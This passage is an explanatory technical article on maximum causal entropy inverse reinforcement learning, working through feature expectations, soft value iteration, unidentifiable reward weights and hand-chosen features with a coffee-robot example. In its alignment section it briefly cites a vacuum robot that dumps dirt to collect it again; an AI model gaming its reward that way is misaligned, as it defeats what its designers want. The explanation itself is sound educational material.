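# Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the need to specify features

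## What the method infers and what it must be told

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores each situation or action, and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer preferences from behaviour, by looking for a reward that would explain recordings of someone's actions. Maximum causal entropy IRL (MCE IRL) dates from 2010, and Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of the problem. In its classic form, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as distance travelled. The method estimates the weights from the recordings, but a person has to list the features beforehand.

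Suppose a robot has to carry coffee from a kitchen to a desk. Instead of giving it rules, its owner carries the cup along the route herself forty times while a camera records her. She goes round the rug, slows down at the doorway and usually takes the shorter way past the table. Anyone watching would guess that she wants the coffee there soon and that she minds a stained rug more than a short delay. MCE IRL makes this kind of guess by calculation.

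Copying her movements would be simpler and might be enough in a flat where nothing ever changes, but it fails once somebody moves the table. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car crossing a city. A car that has copied an expert's right turn at one junction has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited, whereas a learned reward for fast roads with few stop signs still applies there.

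### States, rewards and features

Most of this work describes the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states s (where the robot is, whether it holds the cup), a set of actions a (step forward, turn, slow down), and a distribution of starting states. Its dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. An MDP also has a horizon T, after which the task ends, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, or both. Finally, it has a reward r(s, a).

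A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the average total discounted reward it collects over a run. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function r and a computer searches for a policy with a high return. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), r is not given, and the computer receives demonstrations instead, each a recorded sequence of states and actions produced by a demonstrator.

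The feature map φ turns a state and an action into a list of k numbers. For the coffee robot it might return the metres moved in this step, a 1 if the step touches the rug, and a 1 if the cup spills. The reward weights θ hold one number per feature, and the reward is

θ·φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a).

Suppose MCE IRL returns weights of −1 per metre walked, −5 per step on the rug and −50 per spill. A one-metre step across the rug then scores −6, and a spill is as bad as fifty metres of extra walking. The ratios between the weights show which trade-offs the owner would accept. Here, she would walk up to five metres out of her way to avoid one step on the rug.

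### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Long before machine learning took up the problem, the engineer Rudolf Kalman studied a version of it, asking in 1964 which cost function would make a given controller optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the question for MDPs and worked out which rewards make an observed policy optimal. So many rewards qualify that the policy alone cannot identify the right one.

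Their condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces, is short. Let R list the reward of every state, let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under the actions that the demonstrator takes, and let Pₐ be the table for some other action. The demonstrator's policy is optimal if and only if, for every such alternative,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who keeps following the policy. So the condition requires that the demonstrated action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If R is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the demonstrator did, so even an owner who poured coffee on the floor would count as optimal. Any constant reward also satisfies the condition, because the rows of both tables sum to one and the constant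 cancels.

Researchers call IRL ill-posed because the data do not determine a single reward. The all-zero reward is easy to dismiss, but plausible alternatives are harder to rule out. If the way round the rug is also the way round the dog's basket, then a dislike of the rug, a dislike of the basket and any mix of the two all explain the same forty trips. Gleave and Toyer note that some differences between candidate rewards are harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, while others change what an optimal agent would do, perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached.

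Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal. They picked the one with the widest gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next best, summed over states, with a penalty on large rewards to keep the answer simple. This gives a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But the heuristic is a convention about which answer to report. Forty trips with a coffee cup don't show that the owner's preferences are as strong as the widest gap would make them. In later work, *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the behaviour and leave choosing one for later.

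### What matching the features guarantees

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the difficulty by seeking only a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even if that reward remains unknown.

Their tool was the feature expectation μ(π), the average total of each feature over a whole run of policy π, with the usual discount. For the owner it is her average number of metres, rug steps and spills per trip. Call hers μᴰ, and call her unknown true weights θᴰ, scaled so that their length ‖θᴰ‖ is at most 1. Suppose the robot has a policy π whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of hers. Writing V for the return under her true reward:

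V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ θᴰ·φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = θᴰ·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = θᴰ·μ(π), and likewise Vᴰ = θᴰ·μᴰ

|V(π) − Vᴰ| = |θᴰ·(μ(π) − μᴰ)|

≤ ‖θᴰ‖ ‖μ(π) − μᴰ‖ ≤ ε

The top line uses only the fact that the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The bottom line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the match is exact, ε is zero and the robot earns the same average reward as the owner under every θᴰ, so nobody needs to know which θᴰ is hers.

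This result is strong, but it requires the true reward to be linear in the listed features, as in the top line. If the owner also cares about something that φ leaves out, V(π) is no longer θᴰ·μ(π), and the shortfall can grow with the size of the omitted part. Even when the guarantee holds, it is only that the robot does as well as its owner, so a robot that matches a clumsy owner spills as often as she does.

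In practice the owner's averages come from a finite number of trips. Abbeel and Ng showed that a number m of demonstrations suffices, with probability 1 − δ, when

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

The requirement in this bound grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of features k and does not depend on the number of states.

To find a matching policy, their algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. They tested it on a simulated motorway with fifteen features, covering the lane and the distance to the nearest car ahead or behind. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, which avoided collisions and favoured the right lane, both the driver and the learned policy spent about 60% of the time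 in that lane. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 in this style and +0.234 in the "nasty" style, where the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible.

The weights have the right signs, but Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The proof covers only the behaviour, and the weights are whatever the search used to find it. This is acceptable for somebody who wants a robot that drives like the demonstrator, but more of a concern for somebody who wants to know what the demonstrator values.

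### From matching to maximum causal entropy

Matching leaves a further ambiguity because many different policies produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) set out to remove this ambiguity in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose there are three routes to the desk, of 10, 12 and 14 metres, otherwise alike, and the owner averages 11 metres. A robot that takes the two shorter routes equally often matches her average, and so does one that takes the 10-metre route three times in four and the 14-metre route otherwise. The second robot never takes the 12-metre route, although the owner's average gives no reason to avoid it.

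The method uses the principle of maximum entropy, which comes from statistical physics. Of all the distributions that fit the constraints, it chooses the most random one, because that distribution adds no preference that the constraints do not require. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(θ·f), where f holds the path's feature totals and θ holds the feature weights. In the coffee example, the weight is about −0.42 per metre, and the three routes have probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%.

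The formula doubles as a model of the demonstrator. It describes someone noisily rational, who chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their reward. An occasional 14-metre trip then counts as a lapse and does not wreck the inference. The all-zero reward also loses its charm. A weight of zero per metre would make the three routes equally likely and predict an average of 12 metres, which is not what the owner did. (The rug and the basket are still as tangled as before.)

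Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method, MaxEnt IRL, on GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving over twelve weeks. They described what each road segment adds to a route with 22 counts covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips withheld from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 72.4% for assuming the fastest route.

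Road networks suited the method because turning left reliably puts a car on the left-hand road. For settings where actions have uncertain results, the 2008 paper used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Suppose the short way to the desk crosses a freshly mopped floor. The owner decides to step and only then finds out whether she slips. A model that scores whole paths can give a high probability to the path where she crosses fast and stays upright, as though she could choose not to slip. Gleave and Toyer trace this error to the entropy of a whole path, which is the sum of the environment's randomness and the randomness of the agent's choices. Maximising that sum favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

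Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, kept only the agent's part. In an MDP the causal entropy is

H(A‖S) = Σ γᵗ H(Aₜ | Sₜ),

the randomness of each action given what the agent can know when it acts, summed over time. MCE IRL finds the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, and soft value iteration, a form of backward planning, does the computing. Where outcomes are certain, it agrees with MaxEnt IRL.

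A helicopter experiment in the 2010 paper also shows why the noise in the model is useful. The experiment gave two methods five deliberately sloppy hovering flights generated in a simulator. A maximum-margin method did badly because no candidate cost function makes flights like these optimal. MCE IRL matches the demonstrated performance on average by construction, and the best controller for its learned cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, often better.

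### What a designer has to supply

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives a template that most methods of this kind follow. Its inputs are an MDP without the reward, a set of demonstrations and the features. The list below gives these inputs for MCE IRL and adds the model of the demonstrator.

| Input | For the coffee robot | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
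| States and actions | Position, cup in hand, wet or dry floor; steps and turns | Designer's judgement |
| Dynamics | Chance of slipping on a wet tile | Measurement, inside a model the designer picks |
| Horizon or discount | The trip ends at the desk | Partly the task, partly judgement |
| Demonstrations | Forty recorded trips | Measurement |
| Model of the demonstrator | She takes better routes more often | Judgement, built into the method |
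| Feature map | Metres, rug steps, spills | Designer's judgement |

Most of what the method infers depends partly on the assumptions it is given, even seemingly technical ones like the discount factor. Suppose the owner accepts a detour now to avoid a spill ten steps later. With γ at 0.9, the smallest dislike of spills that would justify her detour is almost three times what it would be with no discount, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. The assumed dynamics also affect the result, and Arora and Doshi warn that the transition probabilities have to reflect any noise in the demonstrator's movements.

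The model of the demonstrator is also open to dispute. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for learning from imperfect people still assume that a person's policy stays fixed over time. An owner who has just moved in gets better at crossing the flat over her forty trips, and a method with that assumption would treat her early detours as preferences. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) relaxes a different part of the model by using a separate number for how much attention the person pays to each feature. When the person pays little attention to a feature, behaviour varies more and the demonstrations provide less information about that feature's weight.

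Still, a designer can check most of these inputs against an outside standard. For example, they can measure the slipping rate on wet tiles. The feature map has no such standard because it is a claim about what matters to another person. Arora and Doshi say the features should cover every facet of the demonstrator's true reward and distinguish those facets from one another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* calls the choice of features critical to which reward functions a robot can learn.

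Abbeel and Ng note that the linear form can express any reward if every state-action pair has its own feature. But their bound on the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, k, which would then be enormous. The Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 segments, so the method would need at least 300,000 separate weights instead of 22. A weight learned for one floor tile also couldn't be applied to the tiles in another flat. To learn anything general from forty trips, the method needs a short list of features, and somebody has to decide what goes on it.

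### Why alignment researchers care about the list

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and attempts to write down what people want have often failed. A standard example is a vacuum robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it picks up. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again. Inferring the reward from behaviour looked like a way to avoid such mistakes. Arora and Doshi list replacing hand-written rewards with demonstrations first among the reasons for interest in IRL, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents IRL as a possible solution to the problems of manual reward engineering.

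IRL infers how to trade considerations off against one another, which people are bad at stating, but the designer must still list the considerations. Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. They could more easily list what mattered, including distance to other cars, the kerb, pedestrians, speed and a slight preference for the middle lane. They could not say how to weigh these against one another, for example how many metres of following distance are worth one change of lane.

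That saves real work, but Abbeel and Ng's list ends in "and so on", and a feature map has to list every feature. If the coffee robot's designer forgets the dog, the method will return weights for metres, rug steps and spills, but no weight that could express a preference about the dog. In their conclusion, Abbeel and Ng named the automatic construction and selection of features as an important open problem.

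## Calculating the reward weights from demonstrations

Once someone has listed the features, we can calculate the weights, and in a small case we can do it by hand. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has two routes to her desk. The short one has length 1, but its floor is wet one time in five, and she finds out only after setting off. The long one has length 3 and is always dry. She takes the short route on 70% of her trips. The feature map records the route's length and whether the floor is wet, and we don't discount future rewards.

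Her average length is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, and she meets a wet floor on 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of her trips. Her feature expectation μᴰ is therefore (1.6, 0.14), which is the only information about her behaviour that MCE IRL uses.

### How a constraint turns into a reward

Written as an optimisation, the method is short:

maximise H(A‖S) over policies π, subject to μ(π) = μᴰ.

Here H(A‖S) is the causal entropy and μ(π) is the feature expectation of π. No reward appears in the problem. It enters through Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for optimising under constraints. A multiplier is a price on violating a constraint. With one multiplier per feature, collected in a list θ, the objective and the priced constraints combine into the Lagrangian:

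Λ(π, θ) = H(A‖S) + θ·(μ(π) − μᴰ).

For fixed multipliers θ, the term θ·μᴰ is the same for every policy, so the best policy maximises H(A‖S) + θ·μ(π). The second term is the return of π under the reward θ·φ(s, a), so the multipliers act as reward weights. The entropy term H(A‖S) adds a bonus for acting randomly.

The dual function g(θ) is the highest value of the Lagrangian Λ that any policy can reach with weights θ, and the correct weights minimise it. If the policy's walks are longer on average than the owner's, making the weight on length more negative lowers g. At the minimum, the policy's feature averages equal the owner's.

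Minimising g solves the original problem only under certain conditions, mainly that the problem is convex. In a convex problem, a blend of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and it scores at least as well as the two do on average. Ziebart and colleagues called their 2010 problem convex, whereas Gleave and Toyer say it is not convex in general. Both are right because they describe the policy with different variables.

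Gleave and Toyer treat every entry π(a | s) as a separate variable. Suppose the owner goes through the first of two doors in a corridor with probability p and, if she did, through the second with probability q, so she passes the second door pq times on average. If the constraint is that this average equals 0.25, the policies (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.25) both satisfy it, but the policy halfway between them does not, because it gives 0.75 × 0.375 = 0.28. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the causally conditioned probabilities P(A‖S), each of which is the product of the π(a | s) along a whole sequence. Feature expectations are linear in these variables, so any blend of the two policies' P(A‖S) still gives "both doors" a probability of 0.25 and satisfies the constraint.

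Other changes of variable can help. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the method to very large populations of agents, rewrites the causal entropy in terms of how often each state-action pair occurs. Someone who only wants to run the algorithm can ignore the choice of variables, because g is convex in θ whichever variables describe the policy.

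### Planning backwards

For any given weights, soft value iteration finds the best policy by starting at the last step and working back:

Qₜ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′), summed over next states s′

Vₜ(s) = log Σ exp Qₜ(s, a), summed over actions a

πₜ(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s))

Qₜ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and carrying on in the same manner afterwards, and Vₜ(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing an action. At the last step, Q is just θ·φ(s, a) because there are no future rewards. Ordinary value iteration has the same structure but sets V to the largest Q instead of using the log-sum-exp, which is a softened maximum. For two actions worth 5 and 0, the log-sum-exp gives 5.007, but for two actions worth 5 each it gives 5.69, because the entropy bonus is largest when the options are equally good. If the task has no fixed end, the computer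 repeats the equations until V stops changing, and a discount factor below 1 guarantees that V converges to a single answer.

In the wet-floor example, write θ₁ for the weight on length and θ₂ for the weight on a wet floor. Then

Q(short) = θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ and Q(long) = 3θ₁.

With both weights at zero, both routes are worth zero and the model takes each half the time.

In a state that no demonstration visits, the equations do not generally give every action the same probability, although *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) states that the learned policy should. For example, suppose a hallway that nobody walked during the recording has a long side and a short side. The learned weight on length still applies there, so the policy favours the short side. A confident prediction in an unvisited state therefore depends entirely on the features.

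### Counting forwards and correcting the weights

The policy has to face the demonstrations, so the next calculation runs forwards and works out how often the policy reaches each state. Let D₀(s) be the probability of starting in s. Then

Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), summed over s and a

μ(θ) = Σ γᵗ Dₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) φ(s, a), summed over t, s and a

The result μ(θ) is the feature expectation that the current weights predict. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is then a subtraction:

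gradient = μᴰ − μ(θ), demonstrated minus predicted.

A feature's weight rises if its average is higher over the owner's trips than over the model's, and falls if it is lower. With both weights at zero, the model's trips have an average length of 2 and 0.1 of them include a wet floor, so the gradient is (1.6 − 2, 0.14 − 0.1) = (−0.4, +0.04). The wet-floor weight rises at first, although nothing in the story suggests that the owner enjoys wet floors. Her trips include more of them only because she takes the short route more often than the model does.

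The full algorithm has six steps.

1. Average the features over the demonstrations to get μᴰ.
2. Choose starting weights θ, either zero or random.
3. Run soft value iteration backwards to get the policy for θ.
4. Run the forward pass to get the state frequencies and μ(θ).
5. Add α(μᴰ − μ(θ)) to θ, where α is a small step size.
6. Stop if every entry of μᴰ − μ(θ) is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise go back to step 3.

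Steps 3 and 4 take up nearly all the computation, since each visits every state, action and possible next state at every time step. In Heim's running example, ships cross a 100 by 100 grid in four directions, which gives 40,000 state-action pairs. For a voyage of 200 time steps, one backward pass updates about 8 million values, which an ordinary computer does quickly. But adding a second ship's position to the state raises the number of states from ten thousand to a hundred million. The classic algorithm also requires P(s′ | s, a) to be known for all of them.

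Heim's pseudocode gives no stopping rule beyond "until convergence". It sets the step size to λ/t, where t starts at a value such as 1,000 and rises by one each round, and it tunes λ by testing on withheld data. Because the step shrinks, the weights will eventually barely change whether or not the features match. The feature mismatch is therefore a better guide to convergence than the change in weights, and it is measured in the features' own units. With forty trips, chance alone would typically shift the owner's average length by about 0.15, so matching it to three decimal places gains nothing.

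### What the two routes leave open

Starting from zero weights with a step size of 1, the model takes the short route on 69.2% of trips after one round and 69.9% after two. The weights end near (−0.42, +0.04). They reproduce her behaviour exactly, but a reader who interpreted them literally would conclude that she dislikes walking and slightly likes wet floors.

The weights (−0.5, −0.76) fit equally well, and under those she would walk an extra length of 1.5 to avoid a wet floor. The reason is that the model's choice depends only on the difference between the two values of Q. To produce a 70:30 split, that difference must be log(0.7/0.3), or

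−2θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ = 0.85.

This is one equation for two unknowns. Every pair of weights on the line gives the same policy, and more trips of the same kind would only fix the position of the line more precisely. (In a room where the chance of a wet floor was different, these pairs would predict different choices.)

The weights the algorithm returns depend on the weights it starts from. The gradient is always a multiple of (−2, +0.2), so the weights can move only along that direction. Starting from (0, −1) instead of (0, 0) leads to (−0.52, −0.95). Heim's version starts from random weights, so here it would give a different estimate of how the owner feels about wet floors on every run.

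*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves the general version for linear rewards. Two lists of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when g has no curvature along the direction of their difference, and these flat directions are the same at all weights. So a practitioner can compute the matrix of second derivatives of g at the final weights and check for eigenvalues near zero. In the example, one eigenvalue is 0.85 and the other is exactly zero, along the direction (1, 10).

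The size of the weights also needs careful interpretation, because the entropy bonus is fixed and the weights are therefore measured relative to the demonstrator's noise. If the owner took the short route 95% of the time, the right side of the equation would be 2.94, and weights in the same ratio would be three and a half times as large. The larger weights might mean that she cares more about length, or only that she is more consistent. Ratios between weights are safer to interpret, provided the demonstrations determine them.

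### The same weights from maximum likelihood

A statistician might skip the entropy and ask directly which weights make the recorded actions most probable. For a linear reward and plenty of data, this leads to the same place. Soft value iteration gives log π = Q − V, and Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the next V. Adding up log π along a demonstration, with the usual discount, makes the intermediate values cancel on average and leaves

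log-likelihood = total reward of the demonstration − V₀(s₀) + a constant.

The derivative of the first term, averaged over demonstrations, is μᴰ. The derivative of V₀ is μ(θ), because a small increase in a feature's weight raises the value of the starting state by that increase times the expected amount of the feature under the policy. The gradient is again μᴰ − μ(θ).

Economists reached almost the same model in a different way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of both fields, traces their version to a 1987 paper by Rust. In Rust's model, each action carries an extra reward that only the person choosing can see, drawn afresh each time, and the person always takes the action with the highest total reward. If the hidden rewards follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the choices look random to the observer and have exactly the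 probabilities that soft value iteration gives.

The choice between these readings matters to anyone who wants to interpret the weights as preferences. In the usual reading of MCE IRL, the owner's long trips are partly lapses. In Rust's reading, each was the right choice that day, perhaps because a colleague was standing in the short corridor. Both readings use the same equations, so the fit cannot show which is correct.

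In 1993 the economists Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid planning again for every new θ. They estimate the policy directly from the data and then, for a linear reward with K features, solve K + 1 systems of linear equations once. The resulting weights are less precise, because errors in the estimated policy carry over into them. The survey also cites a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the repeated planning, with reported speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

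The likelihood view also allows rewards that are not weighted sums, such as the neural networks used in later methods. The gradient keeps its form, with the derivative of the reward in place of φ, and soft value iteration works as before. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) formulates this as a two-level problem, in which the upper level adjusts the reward's parameters and the lower level finds the policy that follows from them. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same view in applied work, alternating between reward and policy updates and estimating the averages from samples.

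When the reward is a neural network, the guarantee from feature matching no longer applies, because there is no fixed list of feature averages to match. The objective g is still convex in the reward itself, but the reward is not linear in the network's parameters, so the search can stop at a poor solution. Gleave and Toyer say that the method nevertheless seems to work well in practice.

If the reward could be any function of state and action, fitting it would not help explain the behaviour. The survey points out that the reward r(s, a) = log π(a | s) fits any behaviour perfectly. For the owner, this reward is −0.36 for the short route and −1.20 for the long one. These numbers restate how often she takes each route and contain no information about length or wet floors. We can learn something about her reasons from the fit only because the features rule out a reward like this.

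### When the averages cannot match

The cancellation above relied on a large number of demonstrations. Suppose the record has ten trips, seven of them short, and by chance the floor was wet on three of the seven. The demonstrated averages are then (1.6, 0.3). A policy that makes a short trip with probability p averages (3 − 2p, 0.2p). Matching the average length requires p = 0.7, but matching the wet-floor average requires p = 1.5, which is impossible.

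If someone runs the algorithm anyway, the policy settles at 71% short, but the mismatch stays at about (0.016, 0.158). With a step size of 1, the weight on wet floors grows by 0.158 every round indefinitely. The weights are moving along the flat direction, so the predictions don't change, and a programmer who monitored only the predictions would think the run had finished.

Ziebart and colleagues assume in their theorem that some policy can match the demonstrated averages. They note that this holds if the demonstrated averages use the same model of the world as the predicted ones. In the example, this means counting seven short trips as 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 wet floors instead of the three that happened. The effect of bad luck disappears, and μᴰ returns to (1.6, 0.14).

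Their other remedy is to require a match only to within some small ε. In the dual, this slack becomes a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. A common variant subtracts (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood. The gradient becomes μᴰ − μ(θ) − λθ, and the weights stop growing once the penalty balances the mismatch. With λ = 0.1, the ten unlucky trips give (−0.23, +1.62). These weights are finite, but they still imply a liking for wet floors based on three puddles. Regularisation reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. It also makes the answer independent of the starting point by preferring the smallest weights that fit, though this preference is a convention, not evidence about the owner.

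The likelihood does better on these ten trips because it depends only on her choices. She chose seven short and three long, so its best weights lie on the original line. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, on finite data, the dual and the likelihood differ by exactly the gap between the value of the states that occurred and the value the demonstrator could have expected. Here the gap is 0.16θ₂, which the dual treats as if she had chosen it. The gap is zero when actions have deterministic outcomes, and it averages out as the data grow.

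When outcomes are uncertain, the likelihood loss need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, two actions and a single demonstration. The loss is 1.29 at one pair of weights, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between them, so a downhill search might not cross the ridge between the two pairs. They leave open whether any method for uncertain environments can be both statistically optimal and feasible to compute.

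In the directions that the data determine, the squared error of the weights found by solving the dual shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many trips halve the error. For the owner, the combination −2θ₁ + 0.2θ₂ has a value of 0.85 and a standard error of about 0.35 after 40 trips, which would fall to 0.17 after 160. These figures assume that the average wet-floor count is calculated from the known 20%, not from the recorded trips, where it could be higher or lower by chance.

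### A guarantee about the worst case

Why should the most random matching policy be the right prediction? Ziebart and colleagues answered with a theorem about betting against an opponent. A forecaster announces a probability for each action as the states unfold and pays −log P for whatever the demonstrator does, so an action that had a 50% chance costs 0.69 and one that had a 1% chance costs 4.6. The opponent then picks the demonstrator's true behaviour, which may be anything with the right feature expectations. The maximum causal entropy policy solves

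min over P, max over P̃, of E[−log P(A‖S)],

where the average follows the opponent's choice P̃. No other forecast has a lower worst-case loss. (The 2010 paper prints the formula without its minus sign.)

For example, the earlier forecast for the routes of 10, 12 and 14 metres (61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%) has an average loss of 0.90 per trip as long as the owner's routes average 11 metres. The mixture of routes doesn't otherwise matter, because the log of each probability falls linearly with length. A forecast of 75% for the shortest route and 25% for the longest would have a lower average loss if it were correct, but a single 12-metre trip would make its loss infinite.

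The guarantee applies to predictions, not to the reward, and its usefulness is limited by the features the designer lists. If the designer had left out length, the best forecast would give each route a probability of one third, with a loss of 1.10, and it would still be optimal in the theorem's sense.

### Why the entropy has to be causal

Ziebart and colleagues point out that the worst-case guarantee fails for other kinds of entropy. The tempting alternative is to keep the path formula from MaxEnt IRL and multiply in the chance of each outcome:

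P(path) ∝ (product of all P(s′ | s, a) on the path) × exp(θ·f),

where f holds the path's feature totals. This looks harmless, and it avoids soft value iteration. But suppose the owner really hates wet floors and her weights are (−0.5, −10). The two models predict very different trips.

| Trip | Causal model | Path model |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, dry | 21.5% | 68.5% |
| Short route, wet | 5.4% | 0.0008% |
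| Long route | 73.1% | 31.5% |

The causal model takes the short route 27% of the time and the path model 69%. In the causal model, a 20% chance of losing 10 lowers the route's value by 2, which outweighs the benefit of its shorter length. In the path model, the same risk lowers the value by only −log(0.8 + 0.2e⁻¹⁰) = 0.22, because the model applies the soft maximum to the outcomes as well as the actions, as though the owner could choose a dry floor for a small penalty. Only one in 88,000 of its short trips meets a wet floor, but the real rate is one in five. Even if a wet floor were infinitely bad, the path model would still take the short route at least 68.5% of the time.

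Part of this error remains even if one maximises path entropy only over policies that a person could follow. The uncertain floor then adds a bonus of 0.50 to the short route for being unpredictable, and the model takes that route on 38% of trips.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with RiskyPath, an environment that simplifies an example from Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a sure route in two steps, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth −100 otherwise. On average the shortcut is far worse. The path model subtracts only log 2, or 0.69, from the value of the good outcome and does not count the bad one against the shortcut. If the discount is steep enough that arriving a step later loses more than 0.69, the model predicts the shortcut.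 Discounting has the same effect here as the extra length in the wet-floor example.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) still gives the path formula, multiplied by the outcome probabilities, as the likelihood of a trajectory under the best maximum entropy policy. This likelihood is correct when each action has one possible outcome, but not in general.

The error is worse when someone uses the path model to learn weights. With unlimited demonstrations from the owner who hates wet floors and takes the short route 27% of the time, one short trip in five is wet. Chance alone would produce the same rate, so the path model fits best with a wet-floor weight of zero. Length is then the only feature left to account for the long trips. The fitted weights are (+0.5, 0), which describe an owner who doesn't mind wet floors and likes a longer walk.

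## Choosing the features by hand

The wet-floor example assumed two features, length and wetness, without justifying them. On a real project, someone has to choose the features. Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, called feature selection a crucial design choice and noted that earlier work typically made it ad hoc, without comparing the alternatives. A designer who chooses features by hand can at least make the decisions in a sensible order, because each one limits the next.

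### What to measure and how coarsely

MCE IRL compares the trips a demonstrator took with the trips she could have taken, so each feature needs a known value for both. The coffee robot's designer can use route length as a feature because it can be measured even on routes the owner never takes, but can't use the owner's pulse, which is unknown for those routes.

Asking people is a reasonable way to collect candidate features, since they find it easier to list what matters than to say how much it matters. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, asked taxi drivers to rate influences on their routes from 1 to 5. Accidents had the highest average, 4.50, just ahead of construction. Time of day and sporting events both averaged about 4.3, and weather was lowest at 3.62. These ratings are a good reason to try a feature, but they can't replace its weight, because nobody can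 convert a rating of 4.50 into minutes of extra driving.

The designer then has to decide how closely the features should match the demonstrator's reasons. Drivers probably care about time, stress and fuel, while a road database holds speed limits and lane counts. A weight on "interstate" can stand in for low stress where interstates are calm, but it will mislead in a city where they are jammed. Measuring stress directly would be better, but nobody knows how to do it.

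Some quantities can go either into the state or into the cost. The time a car spends on a street, for example, depends on many random events. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues included each street's expected travel time in its cost instead of adding a clock to the state. A clock that counted the minutes of a one-hour trip would have increased the number of states from 300,000 to 18 million. Without a clock, the model cannot represent a driver who changes route because she is running late.

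The coarseness of the features matters because the reward is a weighted sum of them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends weighted sums with Ng and Russell's argument that they keep the computation feasible and that the designer can build any curve into the features. For example, a single weight on miles per hour makes the step from 25 to 35 worth as much as the step from 55 to 65. The taxi researchers instead used four speed bands, each with its own weight. The drawback is that a 35 mph road and a 54 mph road count as the same, while a 34 mph road can have a very different reward.

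### States, actions and what the demonstrator knew

A feature can describe a state, such as being on a wet tile, or an action. A left turn has to be a feature of the action because it isn't a property of either road it connects. Using only state features makes the list shorter and works well when the demonstrator cares where she is and not how she got there.

A feature can depend on past events only if the state includes them. A feature for "tries another card after a rejection" needs the rejection in the state, and every such addition makes planning slower.

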